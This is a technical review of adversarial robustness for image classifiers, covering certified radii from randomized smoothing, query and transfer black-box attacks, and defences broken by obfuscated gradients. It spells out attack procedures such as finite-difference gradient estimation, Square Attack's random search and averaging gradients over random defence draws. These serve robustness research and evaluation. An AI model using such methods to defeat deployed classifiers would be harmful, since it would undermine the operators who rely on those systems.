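1. Moving the centre makes some noisy images more likely and others less likely. The ratio of the new probability density to the old depends only on how far a noisy image lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance.
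2. The attacker gains most if the network's errors are where this ratio is largest. In the worst case, they fill everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
3. That boundary must leave a share p of the original noise on the side of class A, so it is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the clean image.
4. The perturbation moves the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the length of δ. The share of votes for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

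The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With several classes, the defender can also use an upper limit q on the share of the second most common answer, which gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If the error rate in noise is μ, then p = 1 − μ and R = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is the distance in Ford and colleagues' formula. If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the majority vote on the clean image stays correct under every perturbation shorter than 0.23. An attacker may still find a much shorter perturbation that fools the network without the added noise, but a small region of errors contains too few of the noisy copies to change the majority vote.

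The proof uses nothing about the network except p, so inside the radius an attacker gains nothing from knowing every weight or from using a better search method than PGD. Outside it, the gap between attack and noise can be as large as it was without smoothing. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves all its answers unchanged and that R is then exactly the distance to the boundary. The distance ratio for random noise therefore remains about √d.

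In practice, nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it. Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the correct label. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.989, and R is 0.25 × 2.29, or 0.57. If all 100,000 copies got the correct label, p could still be slightly below 1, and the certified radius would be about 3.8σ, or 0.95. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 3.2σ. A larger radius requires far more copies or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the images harder to classify.

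The guarantee also doesn't prevent an attacker from making the classifier abstain. A classifier that votes with a limited number of copies has to abstain when the result is too close. Moving the image to just inside the radius may bring the vote close to even and force the classifier to abstain often, even though the full majority has not changed.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a sample of 500 test images. Certifying each image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds.

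Later versions put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of the classifier. The guarantee still applies because the proof treats the diffusion model and the classifier as one network. Two studies from 2025 refine this approach.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose a noise level for each image separately. Because an attacker might try to change that choice, a second smoothed classifier makes it and certifies a radius within which it stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this one and the radius certified for the classification. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, keep the noise level σ fixed but train the classifier on the denoiser's mistakes. They search for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify, much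 as adversarial training searches for harmful perturbations.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | – | 19% | 12% |
| Denoiser with σ = 0.5 for every image | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% | – |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Cohen et al. and Hedayatnia et al. took the best noise level for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in either row. The figures for a denoiser with σ = 0.5 come from Sun et al.'s comparison. The denoiser cannot certify a radius of 2.0 with 10,000 copies at that noise level. Sun et al.'s method certifies some images at 2.0, in exchange for scoring a few points below the denoiser at radii up to 1.5. The 8.6% advantage that Sun et al. report at radius 0.5 is a relative gain over an earlier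 method with variable noise, from 55.8% to 60.6%.

Hedayatnia and colleagues claim a new state of the art, but their ImageNet figures come from only 100 images. Their accuracy of 74% therefore has a standard error of more than four percentage points, and the method they compared it with scored 68% at the same radius. They certified 62.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1.0. An older method that trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier certified 63.4% and 39.6% at the same radii.

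The certified radii are small compared with the perturbations in common attacks. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, changes each value by about a third of one 8-bit step. A sign attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 has a length of 6.1, or 12 times that radius. Larger images can help the defender if the extra pixels show the same scene in more detail. A classifier that averages a 224×224 image down to 56×56 can tolerate four times as large a σ as one given the 56×56 image directly, and its certified radius is also four times as large.

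## Attackers who have queries or a similar model instead of the weights

A query attacker has only the network's outputs, and a transfer attacker has only a similar network. The closer either comes to matching a white-box attacker's performance at the same budget, the less of the gap between attack and noise depends on knowing the weights.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker without the weights can still measure the gradient, one input value at a time. The attacker raises one value by a small step h, lowers it by the same step, and submits both images. The slope for value i is then about

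(L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is a change of 1 in value i alone. This method of finite differences takes two queries per value, or 2d in total, which is 1,568 for an MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. For a 299×299 colour photograph, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) puts the cost at 536,406 queries. That pays for one gradient at one point, so an attack with ten steps costs ten times as much.

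An attacker can save queries by measuring the slope along m random directions instead of along each of the d input values. Because the estimate covers only those directions, the attack on a linear classifier is about √m times as effective as typical noise, instead of √d times. With two queries per direction, N queries give a factor of √(N/2). An attacker could also use N queries to pick the best of N random noise samples, but this doesn't use the results to estimate a better direction, and the factor grows only as about √(2 ln N).

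The table shows how far each attacker moves a CIFAR-10-sized image toward a flat boundary, as a multiple of how far typical noise of the same ℓ2 length moves it.

| Queries | Best-of-N noise | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 768 | 3.1 | 20 |
| 6,144 | 3.7 | 55 |
| 700,000 | 4.8 | 55 |

An attacker with 200 queries and feedback makes twice as much progress as one with 700,000 random draws. The estimate is complete after 6,144 queries, so further queries don't improve it.

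### Success against the number of queries

In *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) compared noise, transfer, query and white-box attacks, using the same ℓ∞ budget for every attack on a dataset (0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10). Their noise randomly added or subtracted the full budget at each pixel, which makes it the best match for a sign attack.

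Their query attacks require the network to return a probability for each class. The logarithms of these probabilities equal the network's raw scores plus a constant shared by all classes, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one class's score from another's. The attacker estimates the gradient of that difference and uses its sign to take one step, as in FGSM, or several smaller ones.

To use fewer queries, they either put the values into random groups of eight and measured one slope per group, or measured slopes along the principal components of a set of images. Principal components are the directions in which the images vary most, and finding them requires data resembling the training set. The published version of the study, *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, adds query results. The table combines results from both versions for a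 convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Queries per image, MNIST | Success | Queries per image, CIFAR-10 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 0 | 8.5% | 0 | 19.4% |
| Transfer, one step | 0 | 80.8% | 0 | 76.6% |
| Transfer, iterative | 0 | 89.8% | 0 | 99.0% |
| Random groups, one step | 196 | 61.5% | 768 | 66.8% |
| Principal components, one step | 200 | 88.1% | 800 | 66.9% |
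| All values, one step | 1,568 | 92.9% | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| White-box, one step | – | 90.1% | – | 86.8% |
| Random groups, iterative | 8,000 | 98.4% | 7,680 | 99.0% |
| All values, iterative | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 | 100% |
| White-box, iterative | – | 100% | – | 100% |

These rates include images that the network got wrong before any attack (0.8% on MNIST and 7.6% on CIFAR-10), so noise caused only about 12 percentage points of the 19.4% on CIFAR-10.

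An attacker who uses queries to estimate the full gradient does as well as a white-box attacker, in both single-step and iterative attacks. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations from the two iterative attacks also have nearly the same average ℓ2 length, 65.7 and 66.1 on the 0–255 scale. Bhagoji and colleagues' claim of up to 90% success for single-step attacks with 200 to 800 queries is based on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 800 queries gave 67% success.

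Knowing what typical images look like helped on MNIST, where principal components beat random groups by 27 points for the same number of queries. On CIFAR-10, principal components made no difference in single-step attacks. When the attacker took several steps toward a particular wrong label, they did worse, with 81% success against 97% for random groups, probably because the attack explores new directions by drawing new random groups at every step, while the principal components stay the same.

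Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked a commercial image classifier, Clarifai's model for detecting unsuitable images, which returned confidence scores. They knew nothing about the model's weights, architecture or training data. With about 200 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 20 of the 21 images sampled (95.2%).

### Random search that keeps what works

An attacker can also use feedback without estimating a gradient. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) make random changes and keep those that help. The ℓ∞ version

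1. adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered by ε at random in each colour channel;
2. picks a square at a random position and sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, again at random for each colour channel;
3. submits the image, and keeps the square if it narrows the lead of the correct class over the next highest class;
4. repeats the last two steps with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

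They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 10,000 queries each. The averages and medians in the table cover only successful attacks.

| Network | Failures, ℓ∞ budget 0.05 | Average queries | Median | Failures, ℓ2 budget 5 | Average queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 0.7% | 616 | 170 |
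| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 | 0.8% | 377 | 109 |

Because no attack can succeed on more than 100% of images, having the weights instead of 10,000 queries could raise the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points under the ℓ∞ budget and 7.1 under the ℓ2 budget.

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the first pattern of random stripes fooled the network on at least half of the images. The attacker had no weights and, at that stage, no feedback, and relied on knowing that convolutional networks are generally sensitive to such stripes. Part of the usual gap between attacks and noise therefore comes from using noise that is independent from pixel to pixel.

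Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a version on ResNet-50 that changed scattered pixels in independent random directions, instead of using squares or stripes. It still never failed, and it needed only 393 queries on average, with a median of 132, for an image with 150,528 values.

The large perturbation budget explains most of this. *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) reports an adversarial distance of 0.209 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Random signs with ε = 0.05 have an ℓ2 length of 19.4 before clipping, about 93 times that distance if both studies use the same pixel scale. If the boundary were flat, a perturbation of this length would have to go only 4.2 times as far toward it as typical noise does. The finite-difference rule gives that factor with 18 random directions, or 36 queries, while random draws without feedback would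 need about 47,000 tries for an even chance of success. Real networks' boundaries are not flat and images differ, but the measured median of 132 queries is much closer to 36 than to 47,000.

A smaller budget would require a more accurate direction and more queries. The ℓ2 results show this. When the length falls from 19.4 to 5, about a quarter as much, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rises from 73 to 616.

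Better search methods have reduced query counts quickly. According to Bhagoji and colleagues, an attack from 2017 used about 510,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image, 67 times as many as their own attack. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, the attack from *Prior Convictions* (2018) averaged 727 queries, ten times as many as Square Attack. A defender who relies on a published query count is therefore assuming that attacks have not improved since.

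### When the network returns only a label

If the network returns only its chosen class, small changes to a correctly classified image usually reveal nothing, because the label stays the same. The attacker has to work at the decision boundary, where a small change can switch the label. A common method starts with an image that the network puts in a different class from the original and moves it toward the original until the label is about to change. It estimates the boundary's direction there, uses the estimate to find a boundary point closer to the original, and repeats.

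To estimate the direction, the attacker makes N small random pushes from the boundary point and notes which of them cross it. The attacker then averages the pushes, reversing those that did not cross. Near a flat boundary, the average makes an angle θ with the correct direction, where

cos θ ≈ 1 / √(1 + πd/2N)

For a CIFAR-10 image, a gradient estimated from 768 labels has a cosine similarity of 0.37 with the true gradient, about the same as one estimated from 768 scores using two-sided differences. A label is nearly as informative as a score if the attacker starts from a point exactly on a flat decision boundary.

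An attacker who sees only labels needs extra queries to reach the decision boundary, and the first boundary point found may be far from the original image, where the boundary faces a different way. Bhagoji and colleagues report that an early label-only attack took up to 1.2 million queries to converge, and that it needed about ten times as many queries as their own attack for the same size of perturbation. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes attacks that see scores as generally stronger than those that see only labels.

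### Attacks computed on a similar network

A transfer attacker sends no queries before the final image. In Bhagoji and colleagues' comparison, a transfer attack that used a wider ResNet as its surrogate succeeded 99% of the time against ResNet-32. The same surrogate was much less useful against a simple convolutional network with 81.4% accuracy. Its best attack there succeeded 37.7% of the time, compared with 22.2% for random-sign perturbations and 100% for the white-box attack.

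Adding surrogates can raise or lower an attack's success rate. On MNIST, computing an attack on two networks at once raised its success rate from 89.8% to 95.0%. Adding a third network, which had no convolutional layers, lowered the rate to 73.5%, although the drop was much smaller with a different loss function.

Transfer is also less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and random noise gives the attacker no control over the label. In these targeted attacks, the best single surrogate succeeded 54.5% of the time on MNIST and 80.3% on ResNet-32, while iterative query attacks and white-box attacks both reached 100% success.

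An attack can transfer because two networks learned from the same data, because they share an architecture, or both. Any part that depends on the particular weights should fail on other networks. He, Katsman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, tried to separate these parts. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights, and

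1. computed an attack on the first copy;
2. computed another attack on the other nine copies together, so that features peculiar to one copy would tend to cancel;
3. subtracted from the first perturbation its component along the second, leaving the part specific to the first copy's weights.

They tested each perturbation on the first copy and on five new copies that had played no part in the calculation.

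| Perturbation | Fools the first copy | Fools the new copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack on the first copy | 68.3% | 46.7% |
| Attack on the other nine copies | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| Part specific to the first copy's weights | 60.2% | 20.3% |

The weight-specific part works almost as well as the whole attack on its own network, but on new copies it succeeds on less than half as many images. It probably still contains some shared material, because it fooled new copies on 29.2% of images when the shared part was estimated from two other copies, and on 24.6% when it was estimated from four. He and colleagues give no figure for random noise, so it is unclear how low the rate would fall if the two parts were perfectly separated.

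Most of the original perturbation was specific to the model's weights. The proportions that He and colleagues report imply that it was at an angle of about 74° to the shared direction. For a linear classifier, a perturbation at that angle keeps 28% of the full effect. At d = 3,072, that is still about 16 times the effect of typical noise, so an attack can transfer even if its shared component is small.

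The attack developed against the other nine copies fooled the first copy nearly as often as the white-box attack did, without using the first copy's weights. The gap between the two attacks depended on the budget.

| ℓ∞ budget, 0–255 scale | White-box attack | Attack from one other copy | Attack from nine other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 39.0% | 14.4% | 25.1% |
| 3.8 | 68.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
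| 7.7 | 81.2% | 73.6% | 81.1% |

At the largest budget, attacks using nine surrogates did as well as attacks using the weights. At the smallest, attacks using the weights did 14 points better than those using nine surrogates and 25 points better than those using one. An attacker with a small budget needs the exact direction, which is the part that differs between copies.

He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of architecture and data using four convolutional architectures. Attacks computed on several copies of one architecture fooled new copies of it more often than they fooled other architectures, by 4 points for SENet-18, 9 for ResNet-18, 16 for DenseNet-121 and 24 for GoogLeNet. Their attempt to isolate the data component is less convincing, because they obtained it by attacking the other three architectures and it therefore also contains whatever those three have in common.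 For ResNet-18, the supposed data component worked better on the other architectures (60.8%) than on ResNet-18 itself (54.8%).

He and colleagues trained their networks for only ten epochs (passes through the data), and longer training might change the proportions. Neither their study nor Bhagoji and colleagues' includes a vision transformer. The drop in transfer between a ResNet and a simple convolutional network suggests that attacks won't necessarily transfer between designs that differ more.

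### Using a surrogate to guide the queries

An attacker with both a surrogate and query access can use the surrogate to choose which directions to query. Suppose 100 directions chosen this way together contain a quarter of the squared length of the target's gradient. Measuring the target's slopes along them takes 200 queries and lets the attacker achieve half of the white-box effect on a linear classifier. With random directions, the same effect would take about 1,500 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 75,000 on a 224×224 photograph.

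*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds such a set of directions. The method computes gradients on a reference network with separate images, keeps the parts that matter most to that network's answers, and uses them to train an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few numbers. Existing query attacks then draw their random directions from this compressed space. The paper reports that attacks need substantially fewer queries, whether they see scores or only labels, even when the reference network and its data differ considerably from the target's.

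They also offer a theoretical reason why a small search space exists. If a network is nearly linear around an image, the shortest perturbation is a combination of the gradients of its class scores. An ImageNet network has 1,000 classes, so these gradients span a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, out of the image's 150,528. But an attacker without the weights doesn't know which space this is, and it changes with the image. Taking signs, as ℓ∞ attacks do, also moves the perturbation outside it. The method depends on different networks' spaces overlapping, which the theory doesn't show.

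Liu and colleagues treated images as matrices and found that about 70% of the relative changes in singular values, which describe a matrix's main patterns, were near zero on ImageNet. A perturbation that is simple in this sense can still be hard to find among all possible simple patterns, so the reduction in queries is better evidence that the surrogate supplies useful directions.

### What the weights add at equal budget

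The next table gives the white-box attacker's advantage in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments, in percentage points of success rate. All attacks on a given network had the same ℓ∞ budget. Each query column uses the better of their methods for that number of queries, and all the surrogates had ordinary training.

| Target network | Over about 62,000 queries | Over about 8,000 queries | Over one surrogate | Over one draw of noise |
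|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 10 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0 | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| MNIST, trained on FGSM | 2 | 28 | 62 | 77 |
| MNIST, trained on FGSM from several networks | 0 | 45 | 91 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on FGSM | 0 | 2 | 70 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on an iterative attack | 3 | 6 | 34 | 36 |

Differences of one or two points are within sampling error. For ordinary networks, feedback and search account for almost the whole gap between attack and noise. For the adversarially trained networks, enough queries also closed nearly all of the gap, but 8,000 were far too few on MNIST.

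An ordinary surrogate loses most of its value against an adversarially trained target. On the CIFAR-10 network trained on an iterative attack, transferred examples succeeded on 23.2% of images and noise on 21.4%, while the network got 20.9% wrong with no attack. A surrogate with the same defence might do better, although Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, found that adversarial examples transferred less well between 13 defended networks than between ordinary ones.

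Query attacks that use more queries do well even against strong defences. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack up to 50 times per image, with 20,000 queries each time, on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. It reduced accuracy to 88.25%, and the best white-box attack known at the time reduced it to 88.13%. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, Square Attack reduced accuracy by 0.75 percentage points more than the earlier white-box attacks. A query attack can't do better than the best possible attack that uses the weights, so the earlier white-box attacks must have missed some inputs that the network misclassifies.

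### Distance after adversarial training

Rahmati and colleagues compared attackers by the length of the perturbation they needed. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarial training raised the length needed by DeepFool, a white-box attack, from 0.209 to 3.618, a factor of 17. The length needed by three label-only query attacks rose by a smaller factor, which was smallest when they had few queries. Adversarial training therefore reduced the white-box attacker's advantage in perturbation length.

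They attribute this to flatter decision boundaries, which make the direction easier to estimate from labels. One of their comparisons supports that explanation. Two of the query attacks needed perturbations of almost the same length on the ordinary network, but on the adversarially trained one, the attack designed for flat boundaries needed much shorter perturbations. DeepFool also converged in a median of two steps on the adversarially trained network, compared with four on the ordinary one. In 2026, Paiton and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10 that adversarial training flattens the boundary.

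Flatness may be only part of the reason. A label-only attack starts from a distant image with the wrong label, and with few queries it doesn't get much closer to the original image on either network. If it gets from a distance of 60 to 30 on the ordinary network and to 40 on the adversarially trained one, the factor is only 1.3, mainly because the attack on the ordinary network is still far from the nearest error. This would also explain why the factor rose with more queries.

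Bhagoji and colleagues' MNIST results seem to show the opposite, since adversarial training raised the white-box attacker's advantage over an attacker with 8,000 queries from almost nothing to 28 points. But the two studies used different datasets, norms, kinds of feedback and measures. A query attacker's perturbation can be closer in length to the white-box attacker's but still just over the budget, and it then counts as a complete failure in the error gap.

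### Query limits and hidden scores

A query limit makes the weights more valuable only if it is low enough, and how low depends on the perturbation budget. Under Square Attack's ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, a limit of 100 queries would do little, because at least half of the successful attacks on each network needed 24 or fewer. Under its ℓ2 budget of 5, the same limit would stop more than half of the attacks on all three networks. On Bhagoji and colleagues' ResNet-32, the iterative white-box attack was 33 points ahead of their best attack with 800 queries.

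An attacker who relies on queries also needs new ones for each image, because the gradient changes from one image to the next. At 7,680 queries per image, attacking 1,000 images takes 7.7 million queries, while an attacker with the weights can prepare all 1,000 images privately. Liu and colleagues note that large numbers of queries to commercial services are expensive and may trigger intrusion detection.

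Hiding part of the scores helps against an attacker who doesn't adapt. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities of ordinary networks to two decimals, their gradient estimation attacks each succeeded on at most 28% of images. The attacks used very small steps, which often change a probability by less than the rounding. The researchers didn't change the attack settings to account for the rounding, so the test doesn't show how well larger steps would work. Rounding also makes the scores less useful to legitimate users.

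If a network returns only a label and hides its scores, attacks still work with enough queries. Hiding the scores therefore protects a network mainly when queries are also limited. Neither measure stops a transfer attack, which sends the network only the finished image.

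## Defences that hide gradients or add randomness

Knowing the weights helps a white-box attacker mainly by letting them compute the gradient. Some defences make the gradient zero, wrong or random but leave the network's errors in place. The white-box attack then fails and the measured gap between attack and noise shrinks, even though an error may still exist well within the budget.

### Nine defences from one conference

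Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their method withstood white-box attackers, but none offered a proof. Seven of the methods relied on hidden gradients, which can arise in three ways:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong. Rounding pixel values has this effect, because a rounded value stays constant between jumps and its slope is zero almost everywhere.
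- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times and feeds each output into the next run. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, the whole chain then acts like one extremely deep network. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, less than 10⁻³⁰ of it is left.

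The next table gives accuracy under attack for the seven defences, first in the original evaluation (where Athalye and colleagues quote a figure) and then under their attacks.

| Defence | Data | Original evaluation | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
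| Detecting attacks by distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Switching off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image to a more probable one nearby) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the image with a generated one) | MNIST | – | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The two remaining defences, adversarial training and a variant of it, did not hide gradients, and their accuracy stayed close to the figures reported in their papers.

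To get around a shattered gradient, the attacker runs the defence unchanged but computes the gradient as if the step that shatters it were smooth. If that step returns an image much like the one it received, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it still points in a useful direction when averaged over many iterations of the attack.

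Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. In the original evaluation, combining the encoding with adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 80%, but a better attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at 47% under the same limit on pixel changes. The encoding made the network less robust because the network had trained against a weak attack.

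### When the white-box attack does worse than noise

A white-box attacker can do anything that a query attacker or a random sampler can. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, point out that query access adds nothing for an attacker who fully knows the classifier, because that attacker can compute the answers privately. If a white-box test finds fewer errors than a query attack or random noise does at the same budget, the test is faulty.

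In one example, a linear classifier has 100 input values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. A defence rounds each value to the nearest tenth before classification. Every test image has values that are already multiples of 0.1 and produces an output of 1.5. An output below zero is an error. The attacker can change each value by at most 0.1 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1).

1. The gradient attack finds a slope of zero for every value, so it leaves the image unchanged and never succeeds.
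2. Random signs move each value up or down by one level. The output falls below zero if at least 58 of the 100 changes lower it, which happens in 6.7% of draws.
3. An attacker who ignores the rounding and moves every value against the sign of its weight lowers the output by 10, to −8.5, and always succeeds.

The faulty test gives an error gap of −6.7 points, while the true gap is +93.3 points. With 40 draws per image, noise alone would make the classifier mislabel 94% of the images.

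The thermometer network showed a negative gap of this kind. The original white-box attack left its accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%. The white-box attacker's apparent advantage over a transfer attacker was therefore −13 points, but it rose to +37 points with the better attack.

A smaller negative gap may only mean that the white-box search stopped too early or had poor settings. That could explain why Square Attack narrowly beat earlier white-box attacks on the TRADES network.

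Comparing the attacks image by image can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the totals. Suppose a white-box attack succeeds on 120 of 1,000 images and noise succeeds on 100, but the white-box attack failed on 60 of those 100. The white-box attack succeeds two percentage points more often, yet it misses at least 60 errors. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting an image as an error if any of them succeeds, which gives 180 errors in this example.

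Other signs of a faulty test are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, that a much larger perturbation budget doesn't produce many more errors, and that an unlimited budget doesn't produce errors on every image.

A white-box test can be unsound even when its attack succeeds more often than a black-box attack. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with large random noise added to its raw class scores, then tested it without the noise. The network kept 88.07% accuracy under PGD with the usual loss, but 0.0% when PGD instead targeted the difference between the scores of the correct class and the strongest wrong class. Both attackers knew every weight. Comparing the first test with random noise added to the images would have exposed the problem only if that noise had fooled the network on more than 12% of them.

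Park and colleagues think the first attack got stuck at a local maximum. Vanishing gradients are another possible explanation. According to their analysis, the training pushes the correct class's score roughly 150 above the others. A wrong class would then have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the computed gradient of the usual loss would be zero too.

### Averaging over random choices

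An attacker facing a randomised defence may know some or all of three things: the network's weights, the defence's procedure (including the probability of each random choice), and the random numbers the defence uses on the attacker's image. Athalye and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the weights and the procedure but not the random numbers.

The gradient for one random draw has a part that all draws share and a part specific to that draw. Only the shared part reliably helps the attacker, because the defence will make new draws when it receives the finished image. Suppose the specific part is three times as long as the shared part and points in an unrelated direction for each draw. The gradient from one draw then has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared direction. Averaging the gradients from ten draws raises the cosine to 0.73, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.96.

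Athalye and colleagues broke the defence that switches off neurons at random by averaging gradients over ten random draws at each step. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Random resizing and padding involves many more random choices, and its designers had dismissed an attack over them as "computationally impossible". Averaging over those choices reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

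Randomness helps against an attacker who knows the weights but not the defence. Sharad and colleagues computed nine kinds of attack on an undefended ImageNet network, reducing its accuracy to 2.8% on average. Adding random noise of up to ±0.1 to each pixel raised accuracy on the attacked images to 67.8%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from about 70% to 64%.

All three randomised defences in the study failed against an attacker who also knew the defence, though they made the attack harder. The attack needed about 45 steps to give its chosen wrong label a probability of 0.6 when the defence added noise of up to ±0.1 and then rounded, and about 140 with noise of up to ±0.2. It also needed a larger perturbation, with a normalised ℓ2 size above 0.035 at the higher noise level, compared with less than 0.02 against defences without randomness. Athalye and colleagues argue that extra computation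 for the attacker isn't robustness. The larger perturbation is a modest gain for the defender.

The attacker may not need to know which defence is in place. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed attacks on a CIFAR-10 network as if it added strong Laplace noise to its inputs, then tested them against other defences. Accuracy fell from 93% to 24% with Gaussian noise, from 92% to 39% with uniform noise and from 93% to 3% with a form of image compression. The attack used only one step that accounted for the assumed defence. An attack with unlimited steps reduced accuracy to zero.

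Averaging worked less well when the network added noise before every convolutional layer and had trained with that noise. Averaging over ten draws of the noise lowered accuracy by only about 10% more than a standard PGD attack, and further draws added little. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that the noise was still hiding useful gradients. A query attack that saw only labels also failed, so comparing the two attacks would not have produced a negative gap. Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute this failure to the attack's use of random steps along the decision boundary, because the noise makes the boundary change at random from one query to the next.

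Random noise can also make the weights more valuable to an attacker, because it weakens attacks that rely on queries. Park and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the probabilities that an ImageNet network returned. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.24 cut the success rates of three query attacks from 69% to 0%, from 100% to 1% and from 92% to 6%.

One of these attacks estimated slopes from steps of 0.0001. If each returned probability contains noise with a standard deviation of even 0.01, the estimated slope has an error of about 71, while a probability's average slope over a pixel's full range can't exceed 1. Repeating every query 10,000 times and averaging the results would still leave an error of about 0.7. In the same study, a white-box attacker overcame the noise by averaging 10 to 100 samples. In principle, an attacker with the weights doesn't need to average at all, because the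 defence adds the noise to the network's output and the attacker can run the network without it.

### Diffusion purification with the draws held fixed

Diffusion purification, a more recent defence, uses a diffusion model to clean an image before classification. The model adds random noise to the image and then removes it in many small steps, which usually involve further random draws. This is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise.

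Estimates of how well this works vary widely. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) lists earlier estimates of accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The original paper reported 70.64%, two later studies found about 46%, and another that removed the randomness found 16.8%.

Liu and Wei ran attacks with different knowledge of the draws. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

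| Draws the attacker used | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| One fixed set, different from the defence's | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| New draws during the attack | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Average over several sets | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| The same set as the defence | 23.7% | 29.5% |

The attacker knew the weights and the defence in every attack. On CIFAR-10, also knowing the defence's random draws gained the attacker another 36 points compared with averaging over them.

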